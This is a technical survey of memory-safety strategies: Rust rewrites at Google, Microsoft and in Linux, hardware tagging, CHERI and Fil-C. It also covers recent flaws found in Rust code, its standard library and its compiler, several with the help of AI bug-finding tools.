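The main drawback is higher memory use. A counter takes only four bytes, but the allocator uses fixed block sizes, so a 4,096-byte request with a counter added now takes up a 5,120-byte block. In the 2024 measurements, the browser process used 5.5 to 8 per cent more memory on desktop computers and about 2 per cent more on Android. Pages loaded as fast as before.

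Google now rates a Chrome bug one severity level lower if MiraclePtr protects against it, so a future fall in Chrome's count of high-severity memory flaws would be due partly to the change in rating. Google rates Android bugs, however, as if mitigations were off.

### Rust in Windows

In April 2023 Microsoft announced that it had begun to rewrite some of the Windows kernel in Rust. Thurrott's *Russinovich* reports that the first of this code has since reached the stable version of Windows, and that Microsoft has extended its use of Rust to drivers. Two of the parts that contain Rust, according to SoftwareSeni's *Microsoft's billion line Rust rewrite*, are DirectWriteCore, which handles text, and kernel code for regions, the shapes that Windows graphics programs use to mark out areas of the screen.

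Microsoft has also worked to make Rust an ordinary choice for its programmers, as Victor Ciura, an engineer on its Rust tools, describes in the Rust Foundation's *Rust Is Tier-1 Language at Microsoft* (2026). Microsoft's C++ compiler has gained many features for hardening, debugging and updating Windows programs. Ciura's colleagues connected Rust's compiler to the part of the C++ compiler that generates machine code, so Rust programs get those features too. More than 100 of Microsoft's project repositories use the result, but Ciura writes that C++ "still dominates" and that many systems will mix the two languages for years.

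In a December 2025 LinkedIn post, Galen Hunt, a senior Microsoft engineer, set the goal of removing "every line of C and C++" from the company's software by 2030. He planned to translate the code with AI and conventional algorithms, at a rate of a million lines per engineer per month, according to The Stack's *Rewriting Windows in Rust*. Four days later he clarified that his team was doing research and that Windows was not being rewritten in Rust with AI; *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* reproduces his clarification. Microsoft's head of communications also denied any such plan, according to Windows Latest's *Microsoft denies rewriting Windows 11 using AI* (2025).

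Microsoft made the 70 per cent figure famous, but it does not seem to have published separate flaw counts for its Rust and C++ code. Ciura's count of repositories shows that Rust is spreading at Microsoft, but not how many flaws it has prevented.

### Linux: from experiment to permanent language

Linux accepted Rust in version 6.1, in late 2022, as an experiment that its developers could still abandon. Miguel Ojeda, who leads the Rust for Linux project, wrote in *rust: conclude the Rust experiment* (2025) that the aim was to find out whether the language was worth the trade-offs "technically, procedurally and socially".

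The social part was the hardest. Linux has hundreds of subsystems, each with maintainers who decide what goes into it. When they change a function, they are expected to fix the code elsewhere in the kernel that calls it. If some of that code is in Rust, either they must learn Rust or someone else must fix it promptly.

This came to a head in early 2025, when Rust developers wanted to add a wrapper that would let Rust drivers use the kernel's code for direct memory access, which lets devices read and write memory without going through the processor. Christoph Hellwig, who maintained that code, refused. The Rust developers offered to maintain the wrapper themselves and keep it in a separate directory, but Hellwig objected on principle to mixing two languages in the kernel and compared the spread of that practice to a cancer. Linus Torvalds, who has the final say over Linux, ruled that maintainers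 could keep Rust out of their own code but could not forbid Rust code elsewhere to use it. Hellwig then gave up maintaining the direct-memory-access code.

Hellwig was right that a second language makes changes across the whole kernel harder, and the maintainers who would have to deal with it were already short of time. Rust for Linux's *Rust kernel policy* partly accommodates this by allowing a subsystem to decline Rust "for the time being", but it calls for flexibility if an important Rust driver needs that subsystem's functions.

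In December 2025 the leading maintainers met in Tokyo and agreed that the Rust experiment had succeeded. The news site LWN covered the meeting in *Leading items*. Dave Airlie, who maintains the graphics subsystem, said the subsystem was "about a year away" from refusing new drivers in C. He also thought the core of the kernel should not depend on Rust for another year or two. One maintainer still worried about support for less common processors.

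The Linux kernel contained little Rust, but the amount was growing fast. Ojeda (2026), in *Lines by C vs Rust*, put the growth at more than fourfold in a year, not counting code copied from outside projects. The Linux Plumbers Conference's *Rust for Linux* (2025) lists seven parts of the main kernel that use Rust, including unfinished drivers for graphics chips and a generator that displays a QR code when the kernel crashes.

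Some of this code runs on ordinary Android phones. Vander Stoep wrote that Android's 6.12 kernel was the first with Rust enabled and included Android's first production Rust driver. That driver is evidently ashmem, which lets processes share memory, since LWN reports that Android 16 phones with this kernel ship a Rust version of it. Millions of devices run it. Linux 6.18 also includes a Rust version of Binder, the driver through which Android's processes communicate.

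At the Tokyo meeting, Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior maintainer, said that Rust drivers were proving far safer than those in C. He gave no figures. The kernel's Rust code had no CVEs at the time, though it received its first later that month. Because there were few Rust drivers and most were new, the absence of CVEs was weak evidence of their safety. A fair comparison would need C drivers of similar age and with as many users.

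Some researchers are trying to contain C drivers without replacing them. Whittaker (2026), in *Google's Kage Project Rethinks Linux Kernel Security With Isolated Device Drivers*, describes Kage, a prototype in which the compiler restricts the memory a driver can reach. An overflow in a driver could still damage that driver's own data, but not the rest of the kernel. Kage has run storage, network and Wi-Fi drivers, and its developers are still studying how it affects speed.

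### Firmware and the Pixel 10 modem

Firmware is the software built into a device's chips. It often has high privileges and little memory, and it lacks many of the mitigations that protect ordinary programs. Most of it is old C code, which makes a full rewrite unattractive.

Google's engineers Ivan Lozano and Dominik Maier recommend adding Rust to firmware one piece at a time, starting with new code and the riskiest old code. SecurityWeek's *Google Pushes Rust in Legacy Firmware to Tackle Memory Safety Flaws* explains how to replace a piece of old C code. The programmer finds an existing Rust library that does the same job and writes a thin layer, called a shim, with the same function names and arguments as the C code, so the rest of the firmware can call it without changes.

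A phone's modem is an obvious candidate for a memory-safe language, because strangers can send it data over the mobile network. It runs what amounts to its own operating system, outside Android's defences. Google's Project Zero had already shown that an attacker could run code on Pixel modems over the internet. In April 2026 Google announced that the Pixel 10's modem had a Rust parser for DNS, the system that translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. According to BGR's *Your Google Pixel 10 Just Got A Major Security Upgrade*, Pixel modem firmware contains tens of megabytes of executable code compiled from C and C++. The new parser closes only one route into that firmware. BGR reports no measured reduction in flaws, and a meaningful count for one parser would take years to collect.

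### The case for keeping C and C++

A vendor that uses Rust only for new code does nothing directly to protect its old code, where better tools may suddenly expose the remaining flaws. Rewriting that code is slow and can bring back old mistakes, as Mozilla discovered. A check that a compiler or processor adds can protect millions of old lines at once, including some that nobody has understood for years. It can also protect the C libraries that Rust programs call and the unsafe code inside Rust programs.

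Of these checks, the one in the C++ standard library has the least overhead. The expression `v[i]` reads an element of a vector, traditionally without checking the index. A hardened library checks the index and halts the program if it is out of range, as Rust does, with no change to the source code. In 2024 Google reported that it had switched on such checks across its server software, which slowed it by 0.3 per cent on average. The checks exposed more than 1,000 bugs, and crashes from invalid memory accesses fell by 30 per cent. Part of that fall may be only because programs now stop at a failed check before they reach the invalid access. The C++26 standard also defines a hardened library.

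This is a remarkably good trade-off, given that people had switched off bounds checks for decades to gain speed. But the library can check only operations that go through it, so it cannot check an index into a plain C array or arithmetic on a raw pointer. It also does not stop most use-after-free bugs.

Bjarne Stroustrup, who created C++, has championed a more ambitious proposal called profiles. A programmer would ask the compiler to enforce a set of rules, such as rules on bounds or object lifetimes. The compiler would reject some violations and insert run-time checks for others, which would halt the program if they failed. Programmers would have to change code that broke the rules, but could do so one file at a time. The C++ committee left profiles out of C++26, so they have no deployment record to compare with Rust's.

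Critics doubt that profiles can handle lifetimes well. If a C++ function accepts two references and returns one, its declaration does not show which of the two the result came from, so a compiler that uses only the declaration cannot determine how long the result stays valid. Rust programmers supply that information with annotations such as `'a`. Sean Baxter, who built an experimental C++ compiler with Rust-style borrowing, argued in 2024 that profiles would need similar annotations to be sound. Defenders accept that profiles will miss some errors, but think a partial guarantee for existing programs is more useful than a complete one that few programmers will use.

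### Memory tagging and Apple's new chips

The processor maker Arm published its Memory Tagging Extension in 2019. The allocator gives each block of memory a small number as a tag and stores the same number in unused bits of the pointer. The processor compares the two on every access. If neighbouring blocks have different tags, the processor stops a write that runs past the end of one block into the next. When the allocator reuses a freed block, it changes the tag, so an old pointer no longer matches.

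Arm's tags have only four bits, and so 16 possible values. If the allocator chooses them at random, an old pointer has about a 1 in 16 chance of matching. A single attempt at an attack would then fail about 94 per cent of the time, and the crash may alert the defenders. An attacker who can learn the tags in advance avoids this risk. Researchers have done so on Google's Pixel phones by measuring side effects of speculative execution, in which a processor starts work before it is known to be needed.

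On Android, users at high risk can opt into tagging. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* announced a version always on for important parts of the system, beginning with the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air. Apple's security guide now lists it for A19, M5 and later processors.

Apple decided that Arm's first design was too weak to stop a determined attacker. In one mode, the processor reported a wrong tag only after a delay, which gave an attacker time to act. The design also did not check accesses to untagged memory, such as global variables, so an overflow from a tagged block could still change them. Apple worked with Arm on an enhanced version, published in 2022, and uses only the mode that immediately stops an access with a wrong tag.

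Tag checks slow a processor down, so Apple limits them to where they are needed. Its allocators already keep different types of data on separate pages of memory, which makes it hard for an attacker to replace a freed object with one of another type. But a 16-kilobyte page can hold many small objects of similar type, so Apple uses tags to separate them. It also designed its chips so that a tag's value cannot influence speculative execution.

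From 2020 to 2025 Apple's own attack team tried to defeat the system. It tried to adapt real exploit chains (sequences of exploits) that spyware had used against iPhones. Apple charts six of these chains, and the new protection stops each at one or more steps. The team could not repair any chain by substituting different memory bugs. Some bugs can still be exploited, notably overflows between fields of the same object, but Apple considers these extremely rare.

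The test was harder than a replay of old attacks because the team also looked for recent flaws that were most likely to survive. But Apple chose the cases and judged the results. The attackers it most wants to stop sell exploits for millions of dollars and have years to study the finished product.

The protection covers the kernel and more than 70 other system processes, and other developers can enable it for their apps. Apple says the effect on speed is minimal but gives no figure, and says it devoted chip area, processor speed and memory to the checks. Users have to buy a new device to benefit. A program halts when a check fails, so a bug that once let spyware in can still cause a crash.

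### CHERI

In CHERI, a processor design from the University of Cambridge and SRI International, a pointer is called a capability and contains an address, the limits of the memory it may reach, and permissions such as reading or writing. The processor checks every access against these limits and permissions and halts the program if a check fails. A hidden bit marks genuine capabilities, and ordinary arithmetic cannot set it, so an attacker cannot forge a capability.

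The bounds check is deterministic, unlike a four-bit tag check, which can pass by chance. Preventing use-after-free bugs requires another mechanism, because a pointer to freed memory still has valid bounds. The system must not reuse freed blocks until it has searched memory for old capabilities to them and revoked those capabilities.

Microsoft's security researchers estimated in 2020 that CHERI, together with other mitigations, would have reliably stopped at least two thirds of the memory flaws reported to the company in 2019. They reached this estimate by analyzing the flaws rather than by testing, since Microsoft did not ship Windows on CHERI hardware.

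A CHERI capability takes up 128 bits, where a normal pointer takes 64, so programs use more memory, and those that assume a pointer fits into 64 bits need changes. The larger obstacle is that CHERI needs "a CPU you probably do not have", as *Fil-C InvisiCaps memory safe C concurrent garbage collection* (2026) puts it. Arm has built prototype boards, and some companies offer designs for small devices, but mainstream phones and computers do not use CHERI.

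### Fil-C

Fil-C, a compiler for ordinary C and C++ with a garbage collector, provides checks of this kind in software. Filip Pizlo, who had worked on implementations of Java and JavaScript, began it in 2023 as a personal project. Alden (2025), in *Fil-C*, explains how the compiler works.

A Fil-C pointer still looks like a 64-bit address to the program, but it also has a hidden capability that records which object the pointer may access. When the program allocates an object, Fil-C stores the object's upper limit just in front of it. When the program writes a pointer into that object, Fil-C creates a second, invisible block of the same size to hold the pointer's capability. The program cannot reach this block, so it cannot corrupt the capability even if it overwrites the visible address with nonsense.

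The loop that cleared one score too many would halt on its fifth write. In the other C example, the call to `free` marks the `balance` block as freed, and the program halts when it tries to store 250 there. The garbage collector does not reuse the block while any pointer to it remains, so the program can't write to a new object there by mistake and go undetected.

Fil-C's website promises "complete memory safety with zero escape hatches", since it has no equivalent of Rust's `unsafe`. CPython, OpenSSH and Emacs run under it with few or no changes. Fil-C can also compile everything a Linux user normally runs, including a graphical desktop. The kernel, Fil-C's runtime and the C library that the runtime calls still need an ordinary compiler. These belong to the trusted base, so an error in any of them could break the guarantee.

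Alden reports a typical slowdown of about four times with Fil-C, and structures that contain pointers take up twice as much memory. The slowdown varies a lot, and another estimate puts it at about 1.5 times for favourable programs. Alden compiled the command shell Bash with Fil-C, used it for everyday work and noticed no difference, because Bash spends most of its time waiting for other programs. All the C and C++ in a program must be compiled with Fil-C. In late 2025 it could not be linked with Rust, and the project had one active contributor. The project has continued to release new versions, and the latest listed on its site is from October 2026, but there is no sign yet of deployment on the scale of Android or iOS.

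There is also a gap in what it checks. A participant in *Purely Technical Discussion*, a thread on a programming forum, gave this example:

```c
struct User {
    char name[16];
    int is_admin;
};
```

If the program copies a long name from an attacker into `name`, the extra bytes run into `is_admin`. Fil-C stops an overflow only when it leaves the object, and both fields are in the same object, so the write succeeds and the attacker may become an administrator. Memory tagging has the same weakness, but safe Rust does not, because it checks the bounds of the array, not the whole object.

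Zig is a newer systems language in which programmers manage memory by hand. Its existing safe modes check array bounds, which should catch an overflow like the one into `is_admin`, at least in Zig code. They do not reliably catch use-after-free errors. In July 2026 Zig's creator, Andrew Kelley, proposed an optional mode inspired by Fil-C. The discussion *New Proposal by Andrew* reports that programs in the new mode would take one to six times as long to run, and that the existing fast modes would stay. Zig code would need few changes, and C libraries could get the same checks.

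Some Zig programmers welcomed the mode for network services and testing. Others asked who would use it, since people who can accept garbage collection already have Go or Java. One preferred a checker under development that would find lifetime errors at compile time, without run-time overhead.

### Rust's advocates against Fil-C's

In the proposal's title, Kelley promised an "actually memory safe (unlike Rust)" mode, and Pizlo has also called Rust memory-unsafe because of `unsafe`. Their argument is stronger than its tone suggests. A Rust program's safety depends on everyone who wrote unsafe code in the libraries it uses, and often on C libraries that Rust's compiler does not check. Fil-C checks the whole program, so it does not require this trust in programmers. It also works on existing programs, most of which will never be rewritten in Rust.

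In *Memory Safety Absolutists*, Sarnacki (2026) defends Rust but also wants Fil-C to succeed. He points out that many programs cannot accept a garbage collector, a large slowdown or the need to recompile every library, and that people often choose Rust for these programs. Safe Rust also prevents data races. The mistakes that Fil-C catches are still in the program, so users get crashes instead of possible attacks. In some systems, an attacker can do real harm just by causing a crash.

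The dispute is partly about how to define memory safety. In a Hacker News exchange with quotemstr, a Fil-C defender who was evidently Pizlo argued that each language sets its own definition, and that Rust's is weaker because it permits `unsafe`. Under Fil-C's definition, a pointer to an object may reach anything in that object, so the write into `is_admin` is safe. A critic could reply that people want memory safety to prevent exactly this kind of damage. Rust's guarantee holds only if the unsafe code a program relies on is sound. Fil-C's checks don't depend on such a condition, but they set looser limits on what a pointer can reach within an object.

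The disagreement about crashes is more substantial. A Zig programmer contrasted a website, which can restart after a crash, with an aircraft's navigation system, where a shutdown during landing could be worse than reading an old value. Rust programs also halt on an out-of-bounds index, but the Rust compiler reports most lifetime errors before the program runs, while Fil-C reports them only when the faulty line runs, possibly years after release.

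Sarnacki asks whether readers would rather prevent 99.9 per cent of issues in all programs, as with Rust, or all issues in 90 per cent of programs, as with Fil-C, and admits that he made the numbers up. Rust is clearly better on those numbers, but that comparison holds only if every program could be in Rust. If a vendor can rewrite only a tenth of its old code, Rust will prevent at most about a tenth of the issues in that code. Fil-C is the better choice for old programs that can run more slowly, provided that somebody maintains it. Rust is the better choice for new low-level code, where few of the arguments for Fil-C apply because there is no existing code to preserve.

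### Which route removes more flaws for the money

The published results measure different things:

| Route | Published result | Published cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rust in Android | One known potential memory flaw in 5 million lines | No figure for training or writing time |
| MiraclePtr | 57% of 168 use-after-free reports mitigated | 5.5–8% more browser-process memory on desktop |
| Hardened C++ library at Google | More than 1,000 bugs exposed, 30% fewer invalid-access crashes | 0.3% of speed |
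| Apple's memory checks | Six exploit chains blocked in Apple's tests | "Minimal" slowdown, new chips |
| CHERI | At least two thirds of one year's flaws, by estimate | New processors, 128-bit pointers |
| Fil-C | Programs that run under it, no flaw count | Often about 4 times slower |

Even results for the same language are hard to compare. *How safe is Zig* describes a Rust database of about 140,000 lines whose developers found only one memory-safety bug despite heavy testing. That is about seven per million lines, compared with 0.2 for Android's Rust code. But the developers counted any memory bug, while Google counted potential vulnerabilities. Each rate is also based on a single case, so the difference could be chance.

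An easy first step would be to test every defence on the same list of past flaws. Researchers would need to choose the list before seeing any results. They could take a few hundred memory errors from programs that already run under Fil-C, and record which ones each defence would have rejected at compile time, halted at run time or missed. This would measure how many known flaws each defence stops, but not how attackers would adapt or what new mistakes a rewrite would introduce.

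That would require a side-by-side comparison. OpenSSL, a C library that encrypts internet traffic, runs under Fil-C, and Rustls does much the same job in Rust. A sponsor could offer equal rewards for finding flaws in both, including crashes and logic errors, and record the hours that programmers spend on each. A large vendor could run a better test by taking a set of similar old components and choosing at random which to rewrite in Rust and which to harden. Random choice would prevent it from giving Rust the easy cases or the best programmers.

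The answer also depends on how widely a program runs. Suppose that rewriting a service in Rust costs $2 million, a server costs $5,000 a year, and Fil-C makes the service four times slower. If the service now needs 10 servers, it would need 30 more, at $150,000 a year, and the added expense would take over 13 years to match the cost of the rewrite. If it now needs 100 servers, the extra cost would be $1.5 million a year and would exceed the cost of the rewrite after 16 months. These prices are invented, and a vendor could substitute its own. The calculation is different for phones, because the vendor cannot add processors after the sale and slow checks shorten every user's battery life.

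## Flaws found in Rust code, its library and its compiler

Even a program written entirely in safe Rust relies on unsafe code in its libraries and on the compiler that checked it. In 2025 and 2026, people found memory-safety flaws in Rust applications, the standard library and the compiler, often with the help of AI tools.

### An overflow in an image decoder

By late 2025, Google had found only one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's Rust code. It was in CrabbyAVIF, a library that decodes AVIF images. Its entry in the public catalogue, CVE-2025-48530, attributes it to an incorrect bounds check. In safe Rust, such a mistake would at worst cause a panic, because the program checks every index automatically. But this code was unsafe Rust, so the only check was the one the programmers had written.

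Scudo, Android's memory allocator, stopped the overflow before it could damage other data. Scudo surrounds each large block with guard pages, stretches of memory that the program may not touch. The overflow ran off the end of its block into a guard page, which crashed the program. Vander Stoep wrote that this made the flaw impossible to exploit on phones with Scudo. Some phone makers use other allocators, so Google still assigned a CVE and tracked the fix until it was in place.

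The crash also helped Google notice the bug, but the crash reports did not make clear that an overflow was the cause, which slowed the response until Google improved the reports. A mitigation designed for C and C++ had protected a Rust library. Rust's developers expect to need such mitigations. Rust's *Exploit Mitigations* documents the protections that the compiler can add to a program, and mentions that unsafe code in the standard library has led to memory corruption before.

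### The first CVE in Linux's Rust code

The Linux kernel's Rust code received its first CVE, CVE-2025-68260, in December 2025. The flaw was in the Rust version of Binder, which had appeared in Linux 6.18 weeks earlier.

Binder keeps some of its records in doubly linked lists. To remove a record, a thread has to change the pointers in the records on either side, and memory can be corrupted if another thread changes the same pointers at the same time. The removal code was therefore in an unsafe block. According to a comment beside it, the removal was safe because a record was always either in its owner's list, which the thread had locked, or in no list.

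That was not quite true. When Binder shut down an owner, another function locked the list, moved all the records to a temporary list, released the lock and went through the temporary list. Meanwhile, a second thread could lock the original list and remove a record that was now on the temporary one. Both threads then changed the same pointers, which could crash the kernel. The developers fixed this by taking records off the original list one at a time.

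The mistake was in the shutdown function, which was safe code, and the unsafe block did not need to change. A reviewer who read only the unsafe block and its comment would have found nothing wrong. Jung warned about this situation in 2016, when he argued that reviewers must read the whole module.

When Kroah-Hartman announced the CVE, he pointed out that the kernel team had issued 159 others for C code the same day. The kernel contains far more C than Rust, so the ratio is no evidence that Rust is safer.

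### A scan of Rust packages

The packages that programmers download from Rust's public registry also have flaws. In August 2026 the security researcher Sergey Gordeychik, using the name Sergei G, posted *rust-in-peace* (2026) to a mailing list. It gives the results of an AI-assisted search through popular packages and some larger programs that use them. Gordeychik confirmed 63 findings by running code that reproduced each one. Maintainers received 71 reports and had fixed or otherwise resolved 33 of them. Two of the bugs were in Chromium's Rust code for images, three were in text-layout software from the HarfBuzz and Google Fonts projects, and six were in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

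It is unclear how many of the 63 flaws are memory errors, because Gordeychik listed the kinds of flaw without counting how many there were of each. Many kinds are unrelated to memory safety, such as panics that an attacker can trigger, inputs that take extremely long to process, and ordinary logic errors. The two kinds that do involve memory safety are soundness bugs and integer truncation that reaches unsafe code. For example, if a program stores the length 4,294,967,300 in a 32-bit integer, only the lowest 32 bits are kept, and the stored length becomes 4. Unsafe code that uses this length to allocate memory may then write far past the end of the four-byte block.

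Some of these packages are two or three layers below the program people use. A fix reaches users only after the maintainers of every layer in between adopt it, so a flaw can stay in a browser long after someone has fixed the package it came from.

### Why CVE counts are not like for like

Kobzol (2026) argues in *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++* that the two communities treat potential memory flaws differently, especially in libraries. Kobzol is responding to people who count the CVEs in Rust and C software and conclude that Rust isn't memory-safe.

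The C function `memcpy` copies as many bytes as the caller requests, whether or not they fit in the destination. If a program passes a length that is too large, people file the CVE against that program, not against `memcpy`. By contrast, a Rust library that offered the same function as safe would be unsound, and could receive a CVE even if every program that used it passed the right length.

Rust's counts therefore include flaws that no real program triggers, while C's mostly leave out the same hazards. The comparison also favours Rust in some ways, because less Rust code is in use and people have had less time to search it. A fairer comparison would count only the flaws that an attacker can reach in finished programs.

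### Misplaced trust in the standard library

Almost every Rust program uses the standard library, so an unsound function there matters more than one in an ordinary package. Microsoft's FORGE Lab searched the library with Hyenas, a research version of its AI system for finding vulnerabilities. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, November 2026) reported several memory-safety bugs, some of which let a program written entirely in safe Rust cause undefined behaviour. Bae sorted them into three patterns, in each of which unsafe code relies on something it shouldn't.

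**Trusting code not to panic.** A library function often has to leave data in a broken state briefly while it works. If it calls the programmer's own code at that moment and that code panics, the data may stay broken. An older bug in `String::retain` arose this way. The function keeps only the characters that the caller's test accepts, and moves them along to close the gaps. If the test panicked halfway through, the string could be left with only part of a multi-byte character, which other unsafe code in the library assumes never happens. A program can recover from the panic and keep using the damaged string.

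**Trusting the caller's types.** Rust lets programmers define how their own types behave, and safe code can define them badly. The library's function for joining pieces of text used to read each piece twice, once to add up the lengths and reserve memory, and again to copy the text. A badly written type could return a long text the first time and a shorter one the second. The result could then include memory that the function hadn't filled in, and so disclose old data. This was also an earlier bug, which the developers fixed in 2021.

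**Trusting the underlying system.** The library may ask the operating system to fill a block of memory and report how many bytes it wrote. If that number is too high and the library doesn't check it, safe code may read bytes that were never written.

Bae had already encountered some of these problems through Rudra, an earlier tool that Bae helped to build. According to Georgia Tech, Rudra analysed 43,000 packages and found 264 previously unknown memory-safety bugs, two of them in the standard library. Experts have thus known about panics and badly behaved types for years, and Bae concludes that they are still difficult to get right. Tools have only now become able to find bugs at the boundary with the operating system.

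The contest to verify the standard library could in principle rule out such bugs, but they are hard to catch in practice. Kani, the main tool in the contest, treats a panic as the end of the program, so it can't detect damage that appears only after a program recovers from one. It also works on specific types, so somebody has to think of a badly behaved type and supply it. And a proof about a call to the operating system needs assumptions about what the system returns. If the person writing the proof trusts the system as much as the library's author did, the proof will succeed despite the bug.

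RustBelt has a related gap, since it covers badly behaved types but not the clean-up after a panic. Proofs are getting easier to produce, though. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, reports that the company used its Claude models to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 libraries.

### Two holes in the compiler

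An unsound library function can be traced to an unsafe block, but a compiler bug can cause a program to misuse memory even when no unsafe code is at fault.

In October 2026 a programmer reported such a hole as issue 164250 in the Rust project's bug tracker, under the title *struct's lifetime requirements can be bypassed via covariant field assignment*. A contributor reduced it to a few lines, which look like this with different names:

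```rust
struct Vault<T: 'static>(Option<T>);

impl<T: 'static> Drop for Vault<T> {
    fn drop(&mut self) {}
}

fn main() {
    let name = String::from("Ada");
    let mut vault = Vault(None);
    vault.0 = Some(&name);
}
```

The lifetime `'static` lasts for the whole run of the program, so the first line declares that a `Vault` may hold only data with no shorter-lived references. The `drop` function runs automatically when the program destroys a `Vault` and may rely on that declaration. The last line of `main` puts a reference to `name` into the vault, although `name` lasts only until the end of the function. The compiler should reject this line but accepts it.

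Nothing bad happens here, because `drop` is empty. But a `drop` function that stored the reference somewhere permanent would leave the program with a pointer to freed memory, as the original report demonstrated.

*What the 11-year-old Rust borrow checker bug means* (Owen, 2026) reports that contributors found one variant of the bug that compiles in every version since 1.18, from 2017, and another that has misbehaved since version 1.4, from 2015. One contributor also triggered the bug by putting two values in an array, and suspected that the compiler generally fails to check such lifetime requirements when it determines whether two types match. If so, a repair that covers only assignments to fields won't be enough.

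The Rust project gave the bug its second-highest priority. In a note on the issue, it argued that a bug unnoticed for 11 years could not be easy to hit, and that exploiting it takes a deliberately malicious `drop` function. The second point is a little too strong. In a version posted by shdown (2026), in *В Rust borrow checker обнаружены ошибки, существовавшие 11 лет*, `drop` only calls a function that the programmer supplied earlier, as ordinary clean-up code might, and the supplied function keeps the reference. Still, the complete program would be strange to write by accident. Shdown was struck by how simple the program was, since earlier holes of this kind had needed much more contorted code.

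An AI model found the other hole, issue 160525. A team at Anthropic had asked Claude to prove that safe Rust code can't break the language's rules on types, and wherever the proof failed, the team looked for a program that exposed the reason. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) describes one result, a five-line program that uses a two-dimensional array. To reach an element such as `grid[0][j]`, a program first finds the row and then works out `j`. In this program, calculating `j` removes the row and destroys it. The compiler does not detect the conflict with the reference it is about to create, so the reference points into freed memory.

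Contributors traced the error to an April 2019 test build that turned on the more flexible borrowing rules, under which a borrow ends at its last use instead of at the end of its block. Nicholas Carlini, one of the researchers, is not a Rust expert, and experienced Rust developers checked the example before he filed it in August 2026. The issue was still open on 3 December. Claude found several dozen such violations in all, and some were still waiting for a human check because the team did not want to flood the project with poor reports.

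About 178 soundness issues were open in the Rust tracker at the time. The compiler therefore falls short of the guarantee in many small ways, though this does not mean there are 178 ways to attack Rust programs. A team of Rust developers is rewriting the parts of the compiler responsible for many of these issues. Any fix may break existing programs that compile only because the compiler is too lenient.

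### Anthropic's search for logic bugs

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) reported the Rust flaws as part of a larger study. A program has a logic bug when it breaks a rule it is supposed to follow, such as "decoding a compressed file returns the original". Fuzzers usually miss these bugs because a wrong answer seldom causes a crash.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, describes a test for which researchers collected 21 logic bugs that developers had already fixed. Nine were in the database SQLite, eight in image-png, and four in the compression programs zstd (three) and Brotli (one). Image-png is written in Rust, so more than a third of the test consisted of bugs that a memory-safe language had not prevented.

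The model received the source code from before the fix and could submit up to 1,000 inputs in each run. It scored if any of them produced different results in the old and the repaired versions. The team ran each method three times on each bug, both with and without telling the model which rule the program broke. These are the numbers of bugs that the model Claude Mythos 5 found:

| Method | Rule not given | Rule given |
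|---|---|---|
| Code review by an AI agent | 11 | 20 |
| Informal proofs of correctness | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 13 |
| Fuzzing with AI-written checks | 0 | 1 |

In the informal proofs, the model tries to show, step by step, that the code follows the rule, and treats any step that fails as a possible bug. Symbolic execution uses a solver to work out which inputs lead a program down each path. The 13 bugs credited to this method overstate its contribution, because the model noticed them while reading the code and the solver confirmed only two.

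With only 21 bugs, the difference between 11 and 8 could easily be chance, but the gap between reading the code and fuzzing it is too large for that. Newer models also did much better. In code review without the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of this may be memory, since the bugs were public and Antipov (2026), in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы*, notes that the newer models recalled some of them. But memory can't explain everything, because the same runs found 316 other bugs. Of these, 127 were neither fixed nor known, and the team was reporting them to the developers.

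Proofs found 8 of the 21 bugs when the model wasn't given the rule the program had to follow, and all 21 when it was. Much of the difficulty was in working out what the program was supposed to do. For a compiler or any other program that checks code, the rule is easy to state: it must never accept an unsafe program. This may be why the proof method did so well on such targets.

It did best on Linux's eBPF verifier. Linux lets users load small eBPF programs into the kernel, for example to filter network traffic, and the verifier first checks that each one will use memory correctly. The researchers found more than 100 soundness bugs in it. Antipov explains the cause of one, CVE-2026-98041, which had been there since 2020. The verifier had a rule that certain pointers are never zero. That is true of the full 64-bit pointer, but the verifier also applied the rule when a program compared only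 32 bits, which can all be zero in a valid pointer. It therefore miscalculated what the program could do next and allowed a dangerous read, which could let an ordinary user gain control of the machine. Kernel developers have fixed the bug.

### Accidental errors and hostile authors

The holes in Rust's compiler and in the eBPF verifier are similar mistakes, but those in the verifier are much more serious because of who writes the code it checks.

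When a programmer makes an honest mistake, a hole in the compiler does harm only if the mistake happens to take the rare form that the compiler misses. In 11 years, nobody had reported an ordinary program with the form described in issue 164250. Some cases may have gone unnoticed, but the compiler catches nearly all the use-after-free errors that people write. That is why Android's counts could fall so far even though the compiler had dozens of known holes.

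An attacker can look up the compiler's known holes in a public tracker and write code to exploit one, however rare the pattern is in ordinary programs. The guarantee therefore fails where a system runs untrusted code and relies on the compiler alone to contain it. RedLeaf, an experimental operating system that uses Rust's rules to separate its components, is designed this way, and so is eBPF, with a verifier in place of the compiler. Because of earlier verifier bugs, many Linux distributions let only privileged users load eBPF programs.

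In everyday Rust development, a hostile author can attack through a build script, which is easier than exploiting a hole in the compiler. On 20 August 2026 Rust's security team learned of a malicious package called `proc-macro1`, whose build script downloaded malware. *Атака на пакет arrayref Rust* (2026) recounts that somebody had then published a new version of `arrayref`, a widely used package, that depended on `proc-macro1`. The author of `arrayref` was probably innocent, and an attacker had taken over the author's computer or password. The team removed the malicious versions and blocked the account. Fixing every soundness issue would not have stopped this attack, but reviewing packages or running builds in a sandbox might have.

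### Failures outside the guarantee

*No Room for Bugs* (Hellerstein, 2026) distinguishes rules that every program should follow, such as memory safety, from rules specific to one program, such as "every voter can only vote once". A language can enforce the shared rules for everyone, but its designers cannot know each program's own rules.

Many serious bugs in Rust software break rules of the second kind. corrode, a Rust consultancy, discusses an audit of Rust replacements for standard Unix commands. In the largest group of bugs, the program checks the file at a path and then acts on it, but an attacker changes what the path refers to in between. Rust's standard library makes this mistake easy because its most convenient functions look up the path again each time. Ubuntu 26.04 therefore kept the old C versions of `cp`, `mv` and `rm`. Anthropic's researchers found the same general kind of flaw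 in Caliptra, an open-source security component for chips, where an attacker could swap the firmware after it was checked and before it was loaded.

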